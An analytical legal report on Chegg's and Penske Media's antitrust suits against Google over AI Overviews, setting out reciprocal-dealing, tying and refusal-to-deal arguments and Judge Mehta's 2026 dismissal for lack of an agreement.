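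Other online tools have also lost visitors, though a smaller share than Chegg. *Chegg loses 61% of web visits as chatbots gain 90.82% YoY* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a OneLittleWeb study of 9,531 tools, with data through April 2026. Visits fell by 29% at the study site Quizlet, 25% at the paraphrasing tool QuillBot and 15% at the writing assistant Grammarly, while visits to chatbots nearly doubled. Chatbots can do much of what these tools do, which suggests that they are taking users directly. That doesn't explain why Chegg lost about twice as large a share of its visits as Quizlet. AI Overviews may be part of the reason, but a service that mainly sells worked answers is also unusually easy for a chatbot to replace.

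Chegg's more recent statements to investors have focused less on Google than Schultz's did on the day it sued. Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Chegg’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) quotes Rosensweig as saying in August 2026 that "AI created real headwinds for this company". In November, Chegg attributed the fall in its academic business to lower traffic and fewer subscribers, and said students' wider use of free and paid generative AI services had added to the pressure. These statements carry some weight because Chegg acknowledged the chatbots' effect even though it had good reason to blame Google while it was suing.

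Most likely, chatbots started the decline of Chegg's homework business and AI Overviews then sped it up. Google could still have been responsible for a large loss, but Chegg would have had to separate Google's share of the loss from ChatGPT's to prove its damages at trial.

Chegg sued Google but formed a partnership with OpenAI, which it also regards as a competitor. A possible reason under antitrust law is that OpenAI had no search monopoly it could use to make Chegg hand over its answers, even though it may have taken more of Chegg's customers than Google did.

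### How Chegg's claims differed from Penske's

Both suits rested mainly on reciprocal dealing, and both included monopoly maintenance and unjust enrichment. Penske also brought a tying claim, which was not among the three claims Schultz had announced.

Penske said Google was trying to take over online publishing in general, while Chegg complained about a narrower market for online educational publishing. The narrower market suited Chegg's facts, since an AI answer can replace a worked solution more completely than it can replace a magazine. But Chegg would have had to decide whether that market included ChatGPT. Including it would have made Google look much less dominant, while excluding it would have left out a product that, by Chegg's own account, was taking its customers. Google called the market implausible and denied having market power in it.

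Chegg had more data to support its case than Penske, which offered only a few figures. As a listed company, Chegg published its revenue every quarter, and it could show how quickly its traffic had fallen. The same disclosures would also have helped Google, because in them Chegg had blamed ChatGPT a year before AI Overviews existed.

Chegg and Penske Media jointly asked for oral argument in May 2026, telling Mehta that their claims and briefs differed from those in the *Helena* newspapers' suit "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026). Mehta had just dismissed that suit, which also concerned AI Overviews.

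## Google's case: a better search product that publishers are free to leave

Google answered Chegg and Penske with largely the same defence. It argued that AI Overviews make its search engine better, that publishers choose to be in its index, and that even a monopolist can usually decide the terms on which it does business.

The same lawyers represented both companies, and Google treated the two suits as one. In its November 2025 motion, Google complained that Penske repeated Chegg's allegations "nearly verbatim", according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* (2025). By January 2026, according to MLex, it was telling Mehta that the plaintiffs and their lawyers were "on their fourth complaint", apparently counting two from each company. Google used this history to argue that further amendments would not help. Penske objected that Google was criticising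 two different plaintiffs for amendments that each had a right to make.

### Improving a product is lawful

Someone who wants to know how long a new film runs could look for the figure in *Variety*'s review. Reading it in an AI Overview instead saves her a minute, but *Variety* loses a visit. In Google's view, that loss is the result of a better product, and antitrust law exists to encourage such improvements.

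When Penske sued, the Google spokesman José Castañeda said that people found Search more helpful with AI Overviews and used it more. Google was more pointed in its motions, writing in November that "PMC claims that Google Search now designs its search results page too well." In January it said that Penske wanted search "frozen in time", so that people would have to "speculatively visit websites" to find what they wanted, as PYMNTS's *Google Asks Judge to Reject Media Company Claims Over AI Search Overviews* (2026) reports.

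Google also compared AI Overviews to its older featured snippets and knowledge panels, which it said courts had accepted as lawful improvements, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026). The comparison supported Google's argument that AI Overviews are part of Search and not a separate product.

Antitrust law gives this defence a good deal of support. It protects competition, and a company that loses business to a better product has no claim for that reason alone. Phone makers, for example, did not owe camera makers anything for putting cameras in phones. Judges are also badly placed to decide whether a redesign's benefits justify the harm to other businesses. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind Mehta, told judges to be sceptical of claims that a dominant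 company harmed competition by changing its product's design.

But Microsoft lost on part of its design. It had mixed Internet Explorer's code into Windows and left the browser off the list of programs users could remove. The court found that these choices discouraged computer makers from installing rival browsers, and that Microsoft had not justified them. Penske relies on this part of the decision to show that a monopolist can break the law by how it designs a product.

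Penske also quotes an appeals court's statement in *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010) that design changes "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". But Tyco won that case, after introducing a new system for measuring patients' blood oxygen that did not work with other makers' cheap sensors. The court held that a genuine improvement is lawful unless the monopolist also abuses its power in some other way when introducing it. That exception helps Penske more than the sentence it quotes, because Penske's main argument is that Google, though free to build whatever AI products it likes, abused its search monopoly to get the material for them without paying.

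That reply works better for Penske's unpaid licence fees than for its lost traffic. If Google had bought a licence for *Variety*'s review, Penske would have received a fee, but the woman who wanted the running time would still have had no reason to click. The improvement defence applies more strongly to the lost traffic because much of that loss comes from the product itself, while the unpaid fees come from how Google obtains content. The defence also applies strongly to the tying claim, in which Penske objects to AI Overviews being in Search at all.

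Google also argued that getting content without paying a fee lowers its costs, which antitrust law encourages. It cited a 2018 decision in which Philadelphia taxi owners failed to stop Uber from undercutting them. Penske replied that the court in that case had approved of lower costs because they led to stronger competition, better products and lower prices. People already use Google Search for free, so any benefit to them would have to come as better answers. Penske expects the answers to get worse as publishers run out of money for reporting, a prediction Google called "sky-is-falling hyperbole". Neither side could prove its forecast on a motion to dismiss, so Penske argued that Mehta should leave the whole improvement defence until after discovery.

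### Publishers choose to be indexed

In its May 2025 motion against Chegg, Google said it obtains content for its index only because publishers choose to make it available, according to MLex. In the Penske case, it told Mehta that publishers do this for the "visibility and discoverability benefits," not because anyone coerces them. Any site owner can block Googlebot, and Google says it doesn't sell or guarantee visits, which depend on what users click.

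Google added that a publisher who stays in the index gives up very little. Google's copying doesn't use up an article, so Penske can license the same article to OpenAI, Perplexity or anyone else who will pay. The strongest version of this argument is that Penske stays because it has judged that it still gets more from Google than it gives, even though the deal is worse than it used to be.

Penske says it cannot survive without Google's traffic. It also argues that, under antitrust law, a company can be forced into a deal it was technically free to refuse. It cites *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), in which cable companies needed access to local advertising exchanges that Comcast controlled. Viamedia, a competing seller of advertising, alleged that Comcast would let them in only if they also hired Comcast to sell their ads. The cable companies held out, lost money and eventually gave in. The appeals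 court held that their decision to deal with Comcast "after much financial pain" did not disprove an illegal tie.

Penske is right that the freedom to leave is not a complete defence. If it were, hardly any tie would be illegal, because a buyer can nearly always avoid the unwanted product by going without the wanted one. The strength of the defence depends on how much the buyer would lose by leaving, and whether the seller's market power is the reason for that loss.

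Google's argument that publishers are free to leave was probably the least persuasive part of its defence for Mehta. In his 2025 remedies opinion, he had described publishers as "caught between a rock and a hard place" and said that opting out of crawling altogether was "not a tenable choice". Penske quoted the passage to him at length. But he wrote it in the government's case, without hearing from a publisher. He had found that publishers depend on Google, and many suppliers depend on one large customer that is not breaking the law.

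Google also had a precedent for that last point. In the *Helena* newspapers' suit, its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2024) cited *Kartell v. Blue Shield* (1984) in response to the claim that Google had misappropriated content. Blue Shield, a large health insurer, had barred doctors from charging its patients anything on top of what it paid them. The appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that a buyer may bargain hard over price even if it has market power.

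The two sides also disagreed about whether publishers get search traffic for free. Google called it a "free service", which would make it hard to argue that publishers were overcharged. Penske answered that it provides articles in exchange. Courts, including Mehta's in the government's case, have accepted that companies can compete, and hold monopolies, in markets where customers pay no money.

### The right to refuse a deal

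Google's broadest argument rests on the rule that a business, even a monopolist, can normally choose whom it deals with. This argument would help Google even if Penske were right about almost everything else. According to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*, the January motion presents Google's conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms. On this view, if Google has no duty to index *Variety* at all, it can also set the conditions for doing so.

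The Supreme Court set out the main exception in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). Ski Co. ran three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands ran the other. For years they sold a joint ticket for all four. Ski Co. then demanded that Highlands accept a smaller, fixed share of the revenue. When Highlands refused, Ski Co. ended the joint ticket. It would not even sell Highlands its lift tickets at full price for use in a replacement package. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.

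A jury found that Ski Co. had broken Section 2, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Ski Co. had abandoned a profitable arrangement that its customers liked and turned down money for its tickets, without a convincing business reason. The jury could conclude that Ski Co. was willing to lose sales in order to hurt its smaller rival.

The Court made the exception narrow in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Federal law required Verizon, the dominant local phone company in New York, to let competitors use its network. A law firm that bought its phone service from AT&T alleged that Verizon was handling competitors' orders badly to drive their customers away. The Court held that even if this was true, it did not violate the Sherman Act. It reasoned that companies may invest less if they have to share what they build, and that judges would have to set the prices and other terms of sharing. Unlike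 Ski Co., which had worked with Highlands voluntarily, Verizon had never dealt with these competitors by choice. The Court described *Aspen* as at or near the outer limit of what Section 2 forbids.

*Trinko* also helped Google because the Supreme Court decided the case on the complaint alone, as Google wanted Mehta to do. The Court's later decision in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) brought the rule closer to Penske's facts by holding that a company with no duty to deal with its rivals also has no duty to offer them terms they would find profitable.

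### Penske's reply: coerced terms, not a refusal

Penske Media Corporation says that Google is relying on the wrong doctrine. Google deals with Penske every day, and Penske objects to the condition Google attaches to those dealings, not to a refusal to deal.

Courts treat some conditions on dealing differently from refusals to deal. In *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023), which Penske cites, a dominant maker of industrial insulation was accused of threatening to cut off distributors who bought from a new competitor. An appeals court held that the trial judge should have looked at the practical effect of the threats instead of analysing them as refusals to deal.

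Penske's best authority is Judge Leonie Brinkema's April 2025 ruling in Virginia that Google had illegally tied its online advertising exchange to the software publishers use to manage their ad space. Google argued in that case, too, that it was merely refusing to deal. Brinkema answered that a tying claim does not fail just because the tie can also be described as a conditional refusal to deal. That seems right, since every tie involves a threat to withhold something.

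The comparison is limited, however, because most publishers use only one program to manage their ads. When Google's condition pushed them to use its program, rival programs lost them as customers. A publisher who lets Google use an article can still sell it to Google's rivals. Penske therefore had to argue that competition was harmed in other ways, mainly through the advantage Google gains by not paying for articles.

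Penske also says that *Trinko* concerns rivals who want to share a monopolist's facilities, while Penske supplies Google with an input. This argument fits Penske's account of crawling as a trade, but it fits less well with the start of the same brief, where Penske says that Google's AI products "compete directly with publishers for user attention".

As a fallback, Penske argued that it would win even under the refusal-to-deal rules, citing *Aspen*, because Google had invited publishers into a long, voluntary arrangement and then changed the terms to suit itself. The comparison has some merit, since Ski Co. also began by demanding that a longtime partner accept worse terms. But Ski Co. then stopped dealing and gave up revenue to do so. Google replied that Penske had not alleged that Google ended any existing course of dealing. Google still lists Penske's pages, and by Penske's own account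 Google earns more from the new arrangement. *Aspen* also protects rivals, so to rely on it Penske would have to withdraw its argument that it is only a supplier.

The Supreme Court's worry about judges setting terms applies to only part of what Penske wanted. A court would have to work out a fair price to make Google pay it for each use of an article, but it could make Google drop the condition just by ordering an opt-out, which Penske had said would not be enough.

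### Which of Google's arguments Mehta used

Mehta accepted Google's point that it had never promised anyone traffic. He held that the publishers expected visits but had no agreement (Rao, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, 2026; PYMNTS, *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search*, 2026). According to Press Gazette, he had also accepted Google's argument, in the *Helena* case in March, that Search and AI Overviews are not separate products.

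Because Mehta found that Google and the publishers had never agreed on an exchange, he had little reason to decide whether Google's terms amounted to a refusal to deal protected by *Trinko*. Press accounts of the ruling do not mention a holding on that doctrine, or that he accepted Google's claim that publishers are free to leave. Accepting that claim would have been hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2025.

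He came closest to the product-improvement defence when he said that antitrust law cannot replace legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause. Abu-Fadel reports that he said this while expressing some sympathy for publishers whose work Google reuses without paying. The remark is about what courts can do, so he could have made it without deciding that AI Overviews are an improvement.

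An appeals court may uphold a dismissal for a reason the trial judge never reached, so Google can still use the arguments that Mehta did not need. If publishers persuaded the appeals court that they had an agreement with Google, they would probably then have to overcome Google's argument based on *Trinko*.

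## What the judge decided, and what he left undecided

Penske and Chegg said that Google was harming them and that antitrust law forbade it. Google denied both claims. Mehta accepted that publishers may be losing out because of how Google uses their pages, but he held that the companies had failed to "plead facts sufficient to establish the particular antitrust violations they alleged", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google*.

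The ruling is narrower than a finding that Google's conduct is lawful, so a plaintiff with different facts or a different legal theory could still get a different result.

### From the *Helena* ruling to September

On 20 March 2026, Mehta had dismissed the suit by the Helena and Emmerich newspapers, which own local news sites in Arkansas and Mississippi. According to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026), he found that they lacked standing and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news.

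The ruling was bad news for Penske and Chegg, who had sued over the same product before the same judge, but it did not settle their cases. Their main claim, reciprocal dealing, could rely on Google's power in general search, which Mehta had already found in the government's case. The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) concluded in April that the ruling had weakened Penske's case but not ended it.

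Mehta denied Penske and Chegg's request for oral argument, a hearing at which the lawyers would have answered his questions in person. MLex reported the request on 4 May and the denial a day later. According to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument* (2026), Mehta called the motion "unnecessary" and said he would set argument "if needed" once he was ready to take up Google's motions. Trial judges often decide such motions on the written briefs, so the denial did not show which way he was leaning.

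Almost five months later, on 30 September, Mehta granted Google's motions to dismiss both amended complaints. Chegg's suit was then 19 months old, and Penske's was just over a year old.

The differences from *Helena* affected Mehta's reasoning more than the result. According to Schwartz's *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (2026), Mehta wrote that Penske and Chegg had "failed to allege plausible claims of reciprocal dealing" because they had not shown an actual agreement with Google. That problem would have remained even if they had satisfied him on standing and market power.

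### The result for each claim

Most English-language reports focus on the missing agreement. *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), an article on a Japanese media-industry site, also covers the outcome of the tying, attempted monopolization and state-law claims.

| Claim | Plaintiff | Ground of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | Penske and Chegg | No agreement to trade content for traffic |
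| Tying | Penske | AI Overviews not shown to be a separate product |
| Attempted monopolization | Penske | Market too vaguely defined |
| Monopoly leveraging | Penske | No separate ground reported |
| Monopoly maintenance | Penske and Chegg | No separate ground reported |
| Unjust enrichment (California law) | Penske and Chegg | Dismissed without a decision on the merits |

For Chegg, the table lists the three claims its chief executive announced when it sued. Chegg later amended its complaint and may have added others.

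No ground for dismissal was reported for the monopoly maintenance and leveraging claims, but both were closely related to claims that failed. Penske's monopoly maintenance claim depended on the allegation that Google forced publishers to hand over content, so it was weaker once Mehta rejected the alleged exchange. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that a leveraging plaintiff must show a dangerous probability that the defendant will monopolize the second market. For Penske, that market was online publishing, which was also the subject of its attempted monopolization claim.

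The three reported grounds are largely independent, so a publisher that found proof of an agreement with Google would still have to show that AI Overviews are a separate product before it could win a tying claim.

Mehta held that Penske had not plausibly alleged an agreement. Some reports describe this failure inaccurately. Schwartz, for example, writes that Penske "failed to prove" a formal agreement, but Penske did not have to prove anything to survive a motion to dismiss.

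### Sympathy for publishers, and a problem for Congress

Mehta wrote that he "does not treat Plaintiffs’ alleged harms lightly" and that the court was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in". He also mentioned the effects on journalists, educators and others whose work Google "takes and repurposes without compensation".

These remarks are more sympathetic than a dismissal requires, and they fit what Mehta wrote in 2025 about publishers having little choice. But he did not find that Google has harmed anyone. He wrote of "alleged harms" and had heard no evidence about them. He stated without qualification only that Google reuses content without paying, which was hardly in dispute, as Google argued that it was allowed to do so.

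Mehta called any economic harm from innovation "an issue for Congress", and Rao reports that he also had regulators in mind. Abu-Fadel points out that Mehta did not say Congress should act.

The remark reflects the different powers of courts and legislatures. Congress could require every search engine to offer publishers an opt-out, or to pay them, whether or not the search engine had a monopoly. Mehta could order something similar only after finding a violation of the Sherman Act, which requires elements he thought were missing here. His comments on Congress are not binding, but publishers can quote them when lobbying for a new law.

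### Whether the publishers can try again

Google had asked Mehta to dismiss Penske's claims with prejudice, which would have ended them for good. After a dismissal without prejudice, the plaintiff may file a new suit that tries to fix the fault. For example, in an unrelated case against OpenAI, Judge Colleen McMahon in New York found that news publishers had not shown that OpenAI harmed them by removing authors' names from articles. GZERO Media's *OpenAI scores a copyright win in court* explains that she dismissed the case without prejudice, so the publishers could try again.

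The main news reports do not say whether Mehta dismissed the antitrust claims with or without prejudice. In *Firestone v. Firestone* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that judges should dismiss with prejudice only when no additional facts consistent with the complaint could cure its defects. That standard favours Penske's reciprocal dealing claim, because a publisher might conceivably have letters or contracts that show a bargain with Google. It probably helps the tying claim less, because the difficulty there is the nature of AI Overviews.

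Permission to file again would be worth little without new facts, which are hard to find without discovery.

Federal appeals courts generally hear only final decisions, which end a case in the trial court. A dismissal that ends the whole suit is final even if it is without prejudice, and Abu-Fadel describes the September ruling as appealable. If Mehta had dismissed only the tying claim, Penske would normally have had to take the rest of its case to judgment before appealing that dismissal. If he had dismissed the complaints but invited new versions, the suits would have stayed open and there would usually have been nothing to appeal yet.

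### The claims under California law

The unjust enrichment claims ended without the court considering them, 久遠 reports. Mehta referred to content that Google "takes and repurposes without compensation", which sounds close to what the publishers alleged in these claims, but he did not rule on whether it amounts to unjust enrichment.

Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of case, mainly those under federal law and larger disputes between citizens of different states. Penske, Chegg and Google all have their headquarters in California, so a state-law claim could not qualify on the second ground. But when a plaintiff has a federal claim, supplemental jurisdiction allows the court to also hear state claims that arise from the same facts, which avoids the need for two lawsuits.

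Once a judge has dismissed all the federal claims, the main reason for keeping the state claims is gone, and federal law lets the judge decline to hear them. In *Carnegie-Mellon University v. Cohill* (1988), the Supreme Court said this is usually the right course if the federal claims fail before trial. State judges know their own law better, and little work is lost at an early stage. A federal judge has some reason to be cautious about unjust enrichment in particular, because California courts have disagreed about whether it is a separate claim or only a way of measuring what a defendant owes for some other wrong.

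A federal judge who declines to hear a state claim dismisses it without prejudice, so Penske and Chegg could take their state claims to a California court. Federal law also pauses the deadline for suing while such a claim is before a federal court and for 30 days afterwards.

A California suit would offer the publishers less than the antitrust case. They could seek a fair price for their content or a share of Google's profits from it, but not triple damages under the Clayton Act. Google would probably also argue that copyright law overrides the claim, and Mehta did not indicate whether Penske's attempt to draft its claim to avoid that problem would work.

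### What the ruling does not allow

Some coverage made the decision sound broader than it was. In *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, Bryant (2026) writes that Mehta said antitrust laws don't apply to AI Overviews of news stories. According to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026), antitrust law doesn't apply because Google had no formal arrangement with either company.

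Mehta applied antitrust law and found that the complaints did not meet its requirements. The reciprocal dealing claim, as the publishers had framed it, failed for lack of an agreement. Google is still subject to Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which does not require an agreement and which Mehta had already found Google violated.

Mehta sided with Google but did not decide whether AI Overviews are killing websites, since he took the alleged loss of traffic as given. The headline of Rao's article wrongly presents the ruling as an answer to that question.

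Mehta did not decide whether Google needs a licence to train a model on *Variety*'s reviews or to summarise them, because Penske and Chegg did not sue for copyright infringement. The dismissal therefore does not give Google permission to copy articles. Copyright gives owners rights over the copying of their work whether or not the copier has a monopoly, so a publisher's copyright claim could succeed even if its antitrust claim failed, and vice versa.

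### Reactions

According to Abu-Fadel, none of the parties immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment, and none appears to have made a public statement about the ruling since.

Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, a US trade body for online publishers that was not a party to either suit, was much less reserved. In remarks that Schwartz reproduces, he said that "someone with authority has to address what is happening in the real world". Kint argued that publishers had raised their losses in the government's case, got no help there, and then filed their own suits, which were dismissed.

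Kint's frustration is understandable, since Mehta has expressed concern for publishers in two rulings without giving them a remedy in either. But Kint leaves out that no publisher testified at the remedies hearing. He also dismissed the legal issues as "technicalities", though at least one is more than that, because the text of Section 1 requires an agreement.

Copyright claims remain open, so the technology news site The Information was too pessimistic when it concluded, as Rao reports, that publishers now have few options beyond licensing deals with Google. But the ruling probably weakens publishers in licensing talks, because a threat to sue Google for triple damages under antitrust law is now less credible.

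## Did Google and the publishers have an agreement?

Mehta rejected Penske's and Chegg's central claim because he concluded that they had not described an agreement to trade content for traffic. Nobody disputes that publishers let Google copy their pages or that Google sends them readers. But a site can appear in Google's results for years without its owner signing anything or speaking to anyone at Google, and judges disagree about when an unspoken understanding counts as an agreement.

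### Reciprocal dealing and the dried-onion case

Suppose a carmaker tells a steel company that it will keep buying steel only if the steel company buys its vans. The steel company prefers another maker's vans but gives in because it can't afford to lose the steel orders. This is called reciprocal dealing, and it is an antitrust problem mainly because the other van maker loses a sale it would have won on quality or price.

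The leading case is *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965). Consolidated Foods was a large food company that bought goods from many food processors. In 1951 it acquired Gentry, which made dehydrated onion and garlic, ingredients that many of those processors used. A soup maker that wanted to keep selling to Consolidated now had a reason to buy its onion from Gentry.

Consolidated encouraged this. One of its officials wrote to its distributing divisions that "[e]veryone believes in reciprocity providing all things are equal". By 1958 Gentry's share of onion sales had risen by seven percentage points, while its share of garlic sales had fallen by 12. But Gentry's president admitted that its main competitor made a better product, so the Supreme Court suspected that Gentry would have done worse without Consolidated's buying power. The Court reinstated the Federal Trade Commission's order that Consolidated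 sell Gentry.

Penske Media Corporation cites the case because the Court called reciprocity "one of the congeries of anticompetitive practices" that antitrust law targets. That helps show that reciprocal dealing can be illegal, but not what counts as an agreement. The Commission was challenging a merger under the Clayton Act, so it had to show only that the merger would probably reduce competition, not that any soup maker had agreed to anything. Penske relied heavily on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which does require an agreement.

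The facts also differ in a way that hurts Penske. Consolidated and the soup makers bought goods from each other, so there were clearly two sales, and the question was whether one depended on the other. Google pays publishers nothing for crawling and charges them nothing for visits, so Penske had to persuade Mehta that there was any sale at all.

Federal enforcers used the theory in the 1960s mainly against conglomerates, companies that had bought businesses in many unrelated industries. John Newman, an antitrust professor at the University of Memphis, said in CJR's *The Creative Approach Behind Penske’s AI Lawsuit* (2025) that Penske was applying an "old-school theory" to a modern monopoly. He thought it had a chance where other approaches had failed, partly because courts had recently found Google to be a monopolist. The suit was later dismissed, but not over whether Google had a monopoly.

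### Coerced and mutual reciprocity

Reciprocity is mutual when two companies of similar strength agree to buy from each other because both expect to gain, and coerced when one company uses its greater power to make the other agree. A trial judge in New York discussed both kinds in *United States v. General Dynamics* (1966), in which a defence contractor had pressed its suppliers to buy industrial gases from a business it had acquired. Penske quotes his view that coercive reciprocity is "inimical to a competitive economic society".

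Penske alleged coercion, which fits its account of Google's power but makes an agreement harder to show. Two equal companies that promise to buy from each other have plainly agreed, but a small company that does what a much larger one demands may have agreed or may just be accepting terms it cannot change. Penske therefore had to show both enough pressure to make the arrangement unlawful and enough assent to make it an agreement.

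Penske's preferred definition avoids this difficulty. In *Key Enterprises v. Venice Hospital* (1990), an appeals court in Atlanta said that unlawful coercive dealing occurs when one party has enough market power to "unduly influence" another to favour it, and the other "acts in conformity with the reciprocal arrangement". A publisher that keeps its site open to Googlebot on Google's terms arguably meets the second condition. But the appeals court later vacated the decision for unrelated reasons, so it does not bind even that court, let alone Mehta in Washington.

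Penske also cites *Intergraph v. Intel* (1999), which is closer to Penske's facts than the onion case because it involved intellectual property. Intergraph, which made computer workstations, complained that Intel had used its hold over microprocessors to press for rights to Intergraph's patents. Intel won on appeal because the court saw no harm to competition, so the case is useful to Penske mainly for its definition of coercive reciprocity.

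### When courts condemn the practice outright

Even if there was an agreement, a court would have to decide whether it was unreasonable. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the particular agreement did any harm. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

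Penske wanted the stricter treatment, arguing that coerced reciprocity works much like tying, which courts have often condemned outright. In *Betaseed v. U & I* (1982), which Penske cites, a sugar company processed farmers' beets only if the farmers had grown them from its seed. A rival seed seller sued, and the appeals court analysed the arrangement in much the same way as a tie. In both practices, a company uses power in one market to win business it has not earned in another.

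For a tie to be illegal *per se*, the seller must have market power in the first product, and the tie must affect more than a trivial amount of commerce in the second. Penske said it easily met both tests. Mehta had already found that Google had monopoly power in search, Penske spends "hundreds of millions of dollars" on content, and the Supreme Court once treated $200,000 as substantial. The comparison is a little loose, because what Penske spends to produce an article for readers is not what an AI company would pay to use it.

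Google accepted, according to Penske's brief, that courts judge tying and reciprocal dealing by the same standard. But it argued that courts had too little experience of coerced reciprocity to condemn it automatically, especially in a new technology market where AI Overviews had obvious benefits. Google had a good precedent in *Microsoft*, where the D.C. Circuit refused to apply the *per se* rule to Microsoft's bundling of a browser with Windows because it feared that the rule would deter useful combinations of software.

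Penske replied that the courts in the cases Google cited had full evidence before them, and that Mehta could not choose a standard before discovery. It added that its complaint would survive even under the rule of reason, because it alleged that prices for AI content were held at zero and that publishing had declined in quantity and quality. Google said only effects in the markets for AI content should count. Penske pointed to the *Johns Manville* insulation case, in which the court considered both the market where a company has power and the market where it uses that power.

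A judge who finds no agreement does not need to choose between the two standards. If Penske persuaded an appeals court that there was an agreement, the rule of reason would probably apply, because the *Microsoft* court's worry about condemning new software designs also applies to Google's search page.

### How Penske gets from pressure to agreement

Penske's argument has four steps:

1. Google will list a publisher's pages and send it readers only if it may also use the pages for republishing, training and grounding.
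2. The publisher cannot refuse, because it would lose nearly all of its search traffic.
3. The publisher therefore keeps letting Googlebot in, and Google gets the AI content for free.
4. By submitting to Google's condition, the publisher has agreed to it, however unwillingly.

The partial controls make the first step less absolute than Penske suggests, but the fourth step is the most contested. Section 1 covers any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Penske relied on "combination", arguing that Google created one by forcing publishers across the industry to accept the same terms.

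Penske cited *Viamedia v. Comcast* for the idea that a company can give in to pressure and still be party to an illegal arrangement. The decision supports Penske on coercion but is less helpful on agreement, because the cable companies in that case had clearly made a deal with Comcast when they hired it to sell their advertising.

From early in the litigation, Google said it had never promised to deliver traffic, so the publishers had nothing to exchange their content for. *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (Whitford, 2025) reports that Google told the court in November 2025 that neither Chegg nor Penske had alleged even the "prerequisite agreement". Google also said that the publishers had described unilateral conduct, meaning that each side had acted on its own.

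In *Great Escape v. Union City Body* (1986) and *United States v. Airco* (1974), the cases behind the second answer, courts found that a company had bought from another to "maintain good relations" or to "curry favour". Buying in the hope of getting something back is not an agreement if the other side hasn't committed itself to anything. A publisher that opens its site to Googlebot in the hope of gaining readers seems to be in much the same position.

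Penske argued that these cases were different because the courts had decided them on full records, whereas Mehta had to accept Penske's allegations as true. It said it had pleaded a "bilateral understanding", the opposite of unilateral conduct, using a phrase from a decision Google had cited. In its complaint, which Moran quotes, Penske said that it "allows Google to crawl its websites" and that Google generates traffic to them in return.

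Google also pointed out that it can't make anyone click on a link. Penske answered that Google was obliged to provide "search distribution", a place in the results that does bring clicks. That answer is sensible, since a newspaper that sells a shop an advertisement has made a real promise to print it even if no customers come. But the newspaper and the shop have agreed on a particular advertisement on a particular day, whereas Google tells site owners that it does not guarantee to crawl, index or show any page. It is therefore hard to say what Google owes a publisher under the alleged deal.

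Google's public statements are Penske's best evidence of an exchange. They include the "fundamental fair exchange" post and, according to the complaint, claims that Google rewards publishers of high-quality content with traffic. Search Engine Journal noted that Google has described this reciprocity publicly but denied in court that any such agreement exists. The contrast is embarrassing for Google, but the statements may carry little legal weight, because a company can describe a relationship as fair to both sides without promising anything.

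### What Mehta said at the hearing

Mehta had refused to schedule oral argument in May, but he later held a hearing on Google's motion in the Penske case. The best public account comes from Jason Kint, who attended and whose trade body represents publishers. According to Search Engine Journal, which collected his posts, Google's lawyers described the exchange of crawling for traffic as a "vague historical course of dealing".

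Mehta seemed to side with the publishers. Kint quotes him as saying that it "all seems really unfair" and that Google had improved its product "on the backs of the publishers". Mehta also said that a market was forming for the content AI companies need. Search Engine Journal concluded that Penske's case might survive.

The prediction was wrong, although Mehta had not changed his mind about fairness and again expressed sympathy for publishers in the ruling. His reported comments about Google's power and the publishers' lack of control suggest that he accepted much of their account of coercion, or at least took it seriously, but he could do that and still find no agreement.

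### An expectation is not an agreement

Mehta wrote in the ruling that the publishers had pleaded only an "expectation" that Google would send them traffic if they made their content available for free. He added, in a passage Bryant quotes, that "an expectation is not an agreement" and that search engines routinely send people to websites.

On Mehta's view, publishers may expect traffic from Google, but Google has not agreed to send it. As Singh explains his reasoning, a publisher may get a lot of traffic from Google, a little or none, depending on many factors, and Google does not promise any particular amount. Similarly, a restaurant owner who gives a food critic a free meal expects a review, but the critic has not agreed to write one, even if critics who eat free usually do.

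He also thought that publishers had their own reasons for letting Google crawl their sites. *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* (Tobitt, 2026) reports his finding that they had "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero for crawling. *Variety* would want its reviews in Google's index even if Google had never mentioned an exchange, because people need to be able to find them. Its decision to allow crawling is therefore weak evidence of a deal. This resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Twombly*, where the phone companies' decisions to stay out of one another's territory made sense without any agreement between them.

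The publishers' strongest evidence of an agreement was how long the arrangement had lasted. Google had crawled their sites and sent them visitors for more than two decades, and both sides had planned around it. Mehta rejected the idea that a "historical course of dealing" implied an agreement, according to The A.V. Club. In ordinary contract law, past dealings usually help a court decide what an existing agreement means. A court can sometimes infer a new agreement from conduct, but the conduct has to suggest that each side was committing itself to the other. Twenty years of crawling could also mean that each side found the arrangement useful and was free to stop at any time.

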